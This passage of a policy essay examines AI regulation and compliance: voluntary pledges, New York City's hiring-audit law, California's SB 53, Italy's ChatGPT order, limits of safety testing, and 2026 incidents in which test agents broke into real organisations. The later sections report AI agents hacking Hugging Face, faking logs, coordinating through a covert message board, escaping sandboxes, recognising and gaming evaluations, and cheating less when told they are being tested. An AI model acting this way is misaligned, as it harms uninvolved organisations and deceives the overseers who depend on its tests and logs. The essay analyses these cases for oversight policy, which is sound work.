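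The two results are compatible. A company has good reason to follow advice on preventing explosions, which destroy its own plant and injure its own workers, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If AI companies behave similarly, voluntary standards should work best against failures that hurt the developer or its paying customers, such as an agent deleting a client's database, and worst against harms to strangers, such as a fraudster using a cloned voice on someone who has never bought an AI product.

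The comparison isn't exact. A frontier developer is far more conspicuous than a medium-sized chemical plant, and the six signatories can watch one another more easily than over a hundred chemical companies could. But King and Lenox could do their study only because the law made every factory report its emissions. There is no equivalent public record of the harm each AI model causes, so a future researcher would struggle to tell whether the accord had worked.

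### Which promises last

How much a company must give up to keep a promise seems to explain these records better than anything else. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards cost money and annoyed some legitimate users, but they allowed it to release its model. The promises that failed would have required larger sacrifices. One would have taken a fifth of OpenAI's computing power when every team wanted more, and the other could have made Anthropic fall behind its competitors.

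How a promise fails depends partly on whether outsiders can check it. Nobody outside OpenAI could see how much computing power the safety team received, so the shortfall came to light only when people who knew about it talked to a reporter. Anthropic's promise to pause was public and fairly precise, so the company could not quietly ignore it. It published a replacement and defended the change. Outsiders are better off when they know that a promise has changed, but they lose the protection either way. A vague promise may never visibly fail, because a company can claim to be "advancing privacy" whatever it does.

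These few cases are not a fair sample, because broken promises are more likely to be reported than kept ones. But they are consistent with the evidence from the chemical industry and with the deterrence calculation.

By that reasoning, the signatories will probably meet most of the accord's first deadlines. Hiring an auditor and naming a committee are cheap for companies of this size, and a reporter can find out on 1 January who has done it. Keeping the promise will be harder when an auditor reports that a finished model isn't safe to release. If each month of delay costs the company $500 million in lost profit and the repair takes two months, keeping the promise will cost $1 billion. The accord sets no fine for releasing the model anyway, and the public may never see the auditor's report.

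## Whether binding rules are obeyed and enforced

A law can impose fines for violations, but someone has to notice a violation and act on it. Most AI laws are too new for anyone to know how often that happens. New York City's law on hiring software is older than most, and researchers have examined both whether employers comply with it and how the city department enforces it.

### New York City's hiring law

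New York City enacted Local Law 144 in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023 after two delays. It applies to employers that use software to score, rank or sort people for jobs or promotions, if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Each year the employer must have an independent auditor test the software for bias by race and sex, and must publish the results. It must also tell applicants about its use of the software.

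The auditor's main figure is the impact ratio. If the software puts forward 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 35/50, or 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 has complied. A rejected applicant might still use the figure in a lawsuit under another law. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

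For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for the required documents as a job seeker would. In the autumn of 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers had audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Eleven employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit. Most of the sampled employers were companies that hire Cornell graduates, so shops and restaurants may behave differently.

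These figures are consistent with widespread disobedience but don't prove it. An employer with nothing on its website might not use such software, might email its notices to applicants, or might have decided that the law doesn't apply to it. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit, and each employer decides for itself whether it needs one. Less innocently, the employer might never have heard of the law, might still be looking for an auditor, might have buried the report deep in its website, or might have read the audit and decided to keep it private.

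Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell a breach from an exemption. The compliance rate would be 100% if the law covered only the 14 of 267 employers that posted audits, but only about 10% if it covered half of the 267. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in New York. Another employer in the sample published an audit with a long disclaimer explaining why it didn't have to.

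The published audits were also suspiciously good. Of 386 impact ratios, only nine were below 0.8. But in a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. The highest fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while a discrimination case can cost much more, so a lawyer might reasonably advise a company with a bad audit to risk the fine.

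### What the city missed

The risk of a fine was small. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews among the reasons. According to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, the city's consumer and worker protection department reviewed 32 companies and flagged one problem. The Comptroller's team found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance at the same companies.

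The 17 breaches were only potential ones, because the state's auditors also had trouble telling who was exempt. Suppose all 17 were real and the city would catch one in 17 elsewhere too. The expected fine for a year of silence would then be about $32,000, even if the city proved every case it noticed and always imposed the maximum.

The city depended mainly on complaints, which suits this law badly because applicants rejected by software usually get the same email as everyone else and can't tell that software rejected them. The department has since accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, expect stricter enforcement as a result. Their firm sells bias audits and would benefit, but the department should find more breaches if it starts looking for them instead of waiting for complaints.

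### The first year of SB 53

California's SB 53 avoids part of this problem because it covers only a few very large, conspicuous companies. In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic, for example, published the safety framework that the law requires. It is harder to check whether a company follows its framework than whether it has published one.

The first public accusation that a company had broken California's new AI safety law came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards its own framework required to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also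 work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said that it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

OpenAI also conceded that it had no definitive way to measure that kind of independence. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own staff. SB 53 allows companies to rewrite their frameworks, so OpenAI could have clarified the text before the release instead of explaining it in the model's safety report. The dispute shows a weakness in making companies follow rules they have written themselves, because a company's own unclear wording makes a breach harder to prove. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

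A more serious case arose in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face during an internal test. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the state office that receives incident reports said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. LawAI, a legal research group, concludes that only the law's provision on models that deceive their developers might have applied.

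The official's reading is debatable. Mission Local cites an outside investigation that found the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception of the developer. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably doesn't apply, since OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking skill. It is less clear whether the episode showed the "materially increased" risk of catastrophe that the law also requires, because the law doesn't explain how to measure it. Even the California State Assembly's briefing for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), left out deception when it described reportable incidents as those causing death, injury or over $1 billion in damage.

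By September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened a formal investigation into the hack, though not because of a report under SB 53. At the end of that month he served OpenAI with a subpoena, an order to hand over information, as the California Attorney General's office (2026) announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*. A subpoena is not a finding that anyone broke the law, and the state appears to have imposed no fine under SB 53 by early December.

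The first year produced published frameworks, one disputed accusation and one investigation. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Singer and colleagues, who defend the law, say California must make sure the government hears about enough serious incidents. By that standard, the Hugging Face case was a failure, because legislators learned of it from OpenAI's own announcement. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

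### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Regulators can move much faster when they already have the power to stop a product. On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and some customers' payment details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It also objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had shown no legal basis for training on it, and had done nothing to keep out children under 13. OpenAI blocked Italian users almost at once.

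The Garante used the European Union's general data protection law, which had applied since 2018 and lets an authority halt data processing before it has finished an investigation, so it didn't need an AI law. OpenAI also had no European headquarters at the time, so the Garante didn't have to leave the lead to another country's authority. OpenAI opened an Irish base in 2024, and Ireland's authority now leads on such matters, so Italy would find it harder to act alone.

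In April the Garante listed what OpenAI had to change, and ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. OpenAI had published more about its use of personal data and had given Europeans a form to object to the use of their data for training. Italian users had to confirm that they were adults, or were at least 13 and had a parent's consent, but an 11-year-old could pass this check by clicking the button. OpenAI said it could not yet correct false statements about people, so it offered to delete them. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly over age checks, and OpenAI said it would appeal.

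Economists have used Italy's sudden ban on ChatGPT to study the effects of losing access to it. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) examined more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They estimated that output in Italy halved over the first two working days and then recovered, while more Italians turned to tools that hide a user's location. Their later study of more than 36,000 programmers found instead that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better work during the ban, while experienced ones did less on routine tasks. Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that shares in the Italian companies most exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse during the ban than shares in less exposed ones.

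The change in the programming results makes it risky to rely on either estimate alone. The share prices also reflect investors' fears, which could include a longer or wider ban. These studies measured some of the order's drawbacks but not its benefits, such as how many people used the new form or whether fewer children saw unsuitable answers. The order is therefore good evidence that a regulator can make a company change its product within a month, but not that the changes prevented much harm.

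California has also acted quickly when the harm was visible and the product was on sale. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reports that Bonta's office sent Elon Musk's xAI a cease-and-desist letter in January 2026, after the company's chatbot, Grok, had produced sexualised images of real people.

### Rules that change before they start

A company deciding whether to prepare for a new rule has to guess whether the rule will last. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers training a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government, share their safety test results and explain how they protected the model from theft. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but had not completed it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day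 of his second term.

The new administration said that the order placed needless burdens on companies and threatened American leadership in AI. Critics objected that the government was giving up early information about the most capable models. Reporting probably cost little for companies that could afford to train such models, so the critics' argument seems stronger than the administration's, at least for the reporting requirement, which was one part of a very long order. Executive orders are also easy to undo, and the new president cancelled this one with a single signature less than 15 months after it was issued.

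State laws are harder to remove because Congress has to override them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that companies could not work under fifty sets of rules and that the confusion would help China. Opponents replied that Congress had no comparable protections to replace them with. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

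The administration then tried other routes. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telephones, had already asked whether it could override such laws itself. Bonta and 23 other attorneys general opposed this in a letter that December, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). A newer, narrower draft proposal from members of both parties would set up a federal framework and override state laws on developing AI models for three years, Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports.

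The argument about fifty sets of rules has some merit for a small company that sells software nationwide. It is weaker for frontier developers, because the New York and California laws are now much alike. A stronger national law could reduce harm, but blocking the state laws without replacing them would leave only pledges.

The European Union has postponed, but not cancelled, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus moved the start date from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The European Commission's main reason was that the technical standards were late, so companies would not have known how to comply. Many countries had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules.

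Civil society groups called the wider package a rollback of people's rights, and Europe's data protection authorities asked legislators to keep the delay short. The delay may also let more systems avoid the duties, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling recruitment software in November 2027, for example, may escape duties that would have applied under the old timetable. The delay also penalises firms that spent money to be ready on time, and gives others a reason to wait when the next deadline approaches.

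The Commission's reason for the delay was better than most, because a duty to be "accurate" means little until somebody says how accurate. But the duties to keep logs and to give an overseer the authority to overrule a system depend less on finished standards, so legislators could have let some of them start on time.

Lobbying can also weaken a rule before it becomes law. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators softened SB 53 after pressure from the technology industry. Its vetoed predecessor, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits from January 2026. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face hack. It seems plausible that the bill would have required the hack to be reported, but much less certain that it would have prevented the hack,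 because a yearly audit might not have examined the flaw that the agents exploited.

### Who does the enforcing

Few published figures allow a fair comparison of enforcers' resources. The European Commission says its AI Office has more than 125 staff, but not all of them supervise models, because the office also promotes AI research and industry. The office can also call on 60 independent experts appointed in June 2026. The US Federal Trade Commission had about 1,300 staff and a budget of $425 million in 2024, but these had to cover mergers, fraud and privacy across the economy. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Reuters in February 2026 that his office was still building its AI accountability programme.

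The non-profit METR used about $400,000 worth of AI to investigate the Hugging Face hack, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). That sum, which excludes salaries, is 40% of the largest fine California can impose for one violation of SB 53. OpenAI supplied the AI for free, using a model from the same family as those that had carried out the attack, and limited what the investigators could examine. A regulator with neither the budget nor the legal right to run its own inquiry has to accept such terms or go without an inquiry.

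Regulators also compete with companies for the same few specialists. Since working on Singer and colleagues' report on SB 53, one author has joined the state office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has gone to OpenAI.

Companies can also give money to groups linked to the officials who enforce AI laws. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block a California law on disclosing training data while xAI's lawsuit against it continued. Sludge's *AI Companies Are Funding the AGs Investigating Them* (2026) reports that in May xAI gave $25,000 to a group linked to attorneys general. Such donations deserve attention because elected attorneys general enforce both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. However, $25,000 is a trivial sum for xAI, and the donation doesn't show that any official changed a decision.

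### Does a legal duty make companies comply?

Whether a rule is legally binding is, by itself, a poor predictor of whether companies follow it. All the companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments reported what their models could do, though no law required it, while few New York employers posted an audit under Local Law 144, despite the threat of daily fines. The law didn't cover all those employers, so the comparison makes compliance look worse than it was. It still suggests that companies readily disclose information that makes them look good, and that a legal duty to publish something damaging needs active enforcement.

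Italy's order worked quickly because the Garante knew which company it was dealing with, could see that the product was available, and could keep it off the market until the company made changes. New York City often couldn't tell whether its law applied. California knew whom its law covered but could not examine the models, and it was unclear whether it could require a report of the break-in. These are only three cases, and they concern different kinds of harm, but they fit the Gujarat experiment, in which the factories that cut their pollution were mostly those that faced closure.

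The European Union's rules for the most capable models are closer to the Italian order than to the American laws, but it is too early to say how readily the AI Office will order a model off the market.

Even perfect compliance with a disclosure law would not show that harm had fallen. Suppose every employer in New York posted its audit, and every audit showed an impact ratio of 0.6 for black applicants. Every employer would be complying, but the software would be turning down as many black applicants as before. The audits could still help if applicants sued, if employers switched to fairer software, or if the city set a minimum ratio. To find out whether the audits were helping, researchers would need to know who applied and who got the jobs before and after the law, and Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to publish that.

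## What tests can establish about a model's safety

A law can require a model to be safe only if someone can tell whether it is. The freeze law checks this with 1,000 trials of one simple rule. It is much harder to test whether a frontier model will help a terrorist, deceive its developer or break into a stranger's network.

### What a model can do and what it will do

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software. A behaviour evaluation measures what it will do, such as whether it will cheat to get a better score. A model can be capable of harm without being likely to cause it. People hire locksmiths, even though locksmiths know how to break into houses, because few of them burgle.

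A model that completes a dangerous task in a capability evaluation can do that task. Failure doesn't prove that it can't, because the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time, or the model may have deliberately underperformed. In a behaviour evaluation, one bad act proves that the model sometimes behaves badly, but good behaviour is evidence only about situations like those tested.

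Testers can also run out of hard tasks. In June 2026, the non-profit METR gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit to the model's abilities. The model did so well that METR (2026) said it would need more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. That judgement relied partly on past trends and information from Anthropic, so a law that exempted models below a certain ability might have to rely on similar judgements.

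A capability score can also be too high. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers. Those answers are weak evidence of the model's research skills, but they show that it can identify a test and get around it, which a regulator would want to know.

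### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a model fails a test with probability p, and testers run n independent trials. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, provided the trials represent real use. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

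| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is below | Daily failures at that rate, with 10 million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero. The limit needs to be lower for more serious harms. Ten thousand wrong train times a day would be a nuisance, but one usable recipe for a nerve agent could cause a disaster. Thirty million trials may be feasible if a computer can mark the answers, but not if an expert has to read each one.

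A developer can also pass a safety test by testing enough versions of a model. A model that fails once in 1,000 uses on average has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If the developer tests 20 such versions, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass and can be submitted. The regulator therefore needs the results for every version.

The average failure rate is a poor guide to safety when someone is trying to cause a failure. If a forbidden request succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a person who tries 3,000 independent variations has a 95% chance of getting at least one answer.

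### One right answer and sixteen

Many published scores measure how often a model succeeds on a single try, but *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models succeed every time. The test has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, arranged in 136 groups of four. The questions within each group differ slightly in wording, names or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. From these results, the paper estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each question in a group four times.

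The table gives their results for four of the models. The last column is a calculation that assumes every try has the same, independent chance of success.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries | All 16, if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

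The five best models scored 96–98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% when all 16 tries had to be right. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points on all 16.

The models did better than the last column because their failures were concentrated in particular questions. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. In one group, 15 of the 18 models gave wrong answers to the same version of a question, for a total of 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three versions produced only 11 wrong answers in total. A tester who used only one of those three would have missed the problem, however often they repeated it. Asking one question 3,000 times therefore gives much weaker evidence than asking 3,000 different ones, and the 3/n formula can't be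 applied to both in the same way.

These scores probably exaggerate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the test includes only questions that at least one of several earlier models got wrong. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, which is usually harmless. People scored only 90.8% on the original question from each group. But a company that lets an agent take 16 steps without supervision should care about the chance that all 16 are right.

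### When a model suspects a test

All of this holds only if a model behaves in tests as it does in real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, undermines that assumption. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

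Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of real uses but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 96% of tests, only 120 of 3,000 trials can reveal the problem. The chance that all 120 are clean is about 30%. If they are, the testers would conclude that the failure rate is below 0.1%, when it is 1%. At 10 million uses a day, they would expect at most 10,000 failures a day and get 100,000.

Mythos 5.2 may not be like this imaginary model, since a model can suspect a test and behave normally anyway. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity, and reported that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the test transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or even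 whether it got better or worse. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell how much to discount a good result.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a sandbox (an environment meant to isolate a model from other systems) that it had deliberately weakened. The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. But it also said that suspicion of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, which makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

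The fall from 39% to 3.1% could mean that the newer model is better behaved, better at spotting tests, or both. Opus 5.5 did about as well in the sandbox even though test awareness influenced its choices less often, so spotting tests probably isn't the whole explanation. But the two measurements come from different sets of tests, so this is only a hint.

A more direct method is to run the same test with and without a clue that it is a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without a line identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the line made little difference (57% without and 53% with). This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The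 34% may also underestimate cheating in real use, because the model may have suspected a test even without the line.

A model can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into real organisations' systems that year after testers had told them they were in a simulation. A model that behaves recklessly whenever it believes nothing is real can do damage if it is wrong.

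If tests before release are unreliable, developers can monitor models in use. They often have a second AI system read an agent's actions and written reasoning, and block anything harmful. But in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

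### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers combine these kinds of evidence into an overall argument that a model is safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe unknown misalignment running through all their behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says the company raised the rating from very low because the year's incidents had made the company less certain.

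METR published a review of the misalignment argument in October, titled *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions.

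Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July 2026, as Anthropic said. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

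These conclusions are compatible, because a model with limited capabilities can be safe even if the evidence about its behaviour is poor. But models are becoming more capable. METR examined an early version of Mythos 5.2 that September and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to check (METR, 2026). Each such step weakens the argument from limited capability, so Anthropic will have to rely more on the evidence about behaviour that METR found inadequate.

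METR (2026) had already raised part of this problem when it reviewed Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6 in early 2026. It was concerned that evaluation awareness weakened the alignment tests, which had also missed some minor misbehaviour.

### What a regulator can still require

A regulator who can't confirm that a model is safe can still require precautions that somebody can check.

*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts and recommends that developers track and report changes that make their models harder to oversee. A law could require each developer to state how often a model's output flagged a possible test and how the model's behaviour differed in those cases. It could also require the results for every version tested, which would show whether a developer had kept testing new versions until one passed.

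Security rules don't depend on a model's good behaviour. An inspector can hire hackers to try to steal a model's weights, or check whether a computer inside a test environment can reach the internet. The freeze law could likewise require the database itself to reject every change during a freeze. The inspector would then test the lock, and it would matter much less whether the agent behaved differently under observation. A very capable agent might still break the lock, and locks can fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic disclosed in August that one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse had had a gap for eleven months, according to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

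Outside testers need enough access to be able to disagree with the developer. For a preliminary assessment of Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one employee and ten business days with the model. That can give a fair picture of what a model can do, but ten days is very little time to find rare behaviour. METR later got much more internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that the risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

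Giving testers access doesn't by itself inform the public. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for a related study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that the evidence could help other developers. That worry is reasonable when developers are racing each other, but a law could let testers show a regulator in confidence what they can't publish. The law would also have to settle who chooses and pays the testers, for the reasons the Gujarat experiment made clear.

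Under a staged release, a developer offers a model to a small group first. If 10,000 people each use it 30 times a day and it fails once in 1,000 uses, there will be 300 failures on the first day, instead of, say, 10,000 in a full release. If there are no failures in ten days, or 3 million uses, the failure rate is probably below one in a million. This estimate holds only if somebody would notice every failure and if later users resemble the early ones, which criminals may not. Real use is still valuable evidence because, unlike a test, it doesn't have to imitate real conditions. Weeks of public use of Opus 4.6 without a major incident made METR (2026) more confident that the risk from that model was low.

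Anthropic already stages access in another way, by offering Fable 5.1 to everyone but Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, only to vetted users. This reduces misuse by the public but does little to prevent harm from a misaligned model inside the company, where staff use models first.

The most demanding option is a limit on capability. The government would forbid developers to train or use a model above a set level until they could show that it was safe, so the model would stay forbidden while its safety was uncertain. METR's reasoning partly supports this, since METR thought the risk was low mainly because capability was limited. But the limit would have to be well below the level at which a model becomes dangerous, because testers may not be able to measure the full extent of a model's abilities, as happened with Mythos 5.

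A company is unlikely to keep such a limit on its own, as Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause suggests. Amodei has since defended the withdrawal as necessary for flexibility, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A law would at least remove that flexibility for Anthropic's American rivals too.

### The case for imperfect tests

A failed test is often more useful than a passed one. If a model misbehaves even when it detects signs that it is being tested, there is little reason to expect it to behave better when it detects none. Developers can then fix the problem or withhold the model without knowing how many other problems the test missed.

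British experience suggests that this kind of testing helps. According to a UK government factsheet, AI companies use AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards. AISI's testers timed their own search for a "universal jailbreak", a single trick that defeats a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. The UK government's announcement of the institute's first report on trends in frontier AI said that this time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system they tested was still vulnerable, and the companies might have improved their safeguards without AISI. A few hours' work won't stop a determined group, but it will stop many people who are merely curious or angry.

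A test can miss many dangerous models and still be useful. Suppose 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a test catches 6 of the 10. If developers withhold those 6, only 4 dangerous models reach the public, and the expected harm falls by 60%.

The benefit could disappear if people trust the result too much. Green made this objection to human oversight, which can make a faulty algorithm easier to adopt. In the example, if customers gave every passing model 2.5 times as much access to their money and records as they would give an untested one, and harm rose in proportion, the 4 dangerous models would do as much damage as the original 10. A regulator can make this less likely by controlling what a developer may advertise. For example, it could allow "no failures in 3,000 trials", which customers can weigh, but forbid "certified safe", which encourages customers to stop checking.

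## What happened when AI agents broke into real systems in 2026

In 2026 some safety tests themselves caused harm. To find out how well a model can hack, testers usually give an agent an imaginary target, turn off some of the model's safeguards and tell it to break in. At four companies, agents taking these tests reached the real internet and broke into the systems of organisations that were not involved.

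| Developer | When the agents broke in | How they got online | Known effects on outsiders | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | They exploited flaws nobody knew about | Loss of private data and passwords at Hugging Face; misuse of accounts on four other services | 21 July |
| Anthropic | Four incidents, the earliest in January | Testers had left access open by mistake | Loss of data, deleted records, malicious software on 15 systems | 30 July and 9 September |
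| Meta | Before August | The same mistake | Changes to one company's internal systems | 5 August |
| Google | May | The same mistake | Entry to three companies' systems | 18 September |

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The trouble began two months before the break-in, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in an internal store of software packages. The agents were supposed to work alone, but others found ways to leave messages there too, and the store became a message board. By late May some agents had also used the store to reach the internet, and one team at OpenAI had noticed both the messages and the internet access. When the store crashed on 5 July, the managers who dealt with the crash did not know about the message board. They fixed some flaws, rebuilt the store and let the tests resume.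 By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were online again.

The test consisted of 898 hacking problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Agents that were stuck on these looked for the answers elsewhere and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. From 10 July they broke into its systems, ran programs on dozens of its servers, and took a limited amount of private data and the credentials for its messaging platform. They had already broken into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) updated its first announcement to add that the agents had used publicly exposed passwords to enter four accounts on four other services.

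Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July. By then, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network and taken control of a group of research computers. OpenAI connected this activity to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and told the public on 21 July.

The attack gained the agents nothing. Most already had the answer they needed, but they had read online that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this. Some agents called the attack unethical and left. Another stopped because the attack looked unauthorised, then carried on after a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. In Vaid's experiments, agents that rarely cheated alone similarly copied a teammate that cheated.

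OpenAI blames training that rewarded cheating, agents that rarely gave up on impossible tasks, and its own failure to run its monitors on these tests. It later found that giving the model the same instructions and controls as in ordinary ChatGPT use could make it more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. Customers were therefore probably much safer than the test suggests, but safeguards on the public product did not protect Hugging Face, which was not involved as a customer.

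### Break-ins through an open door

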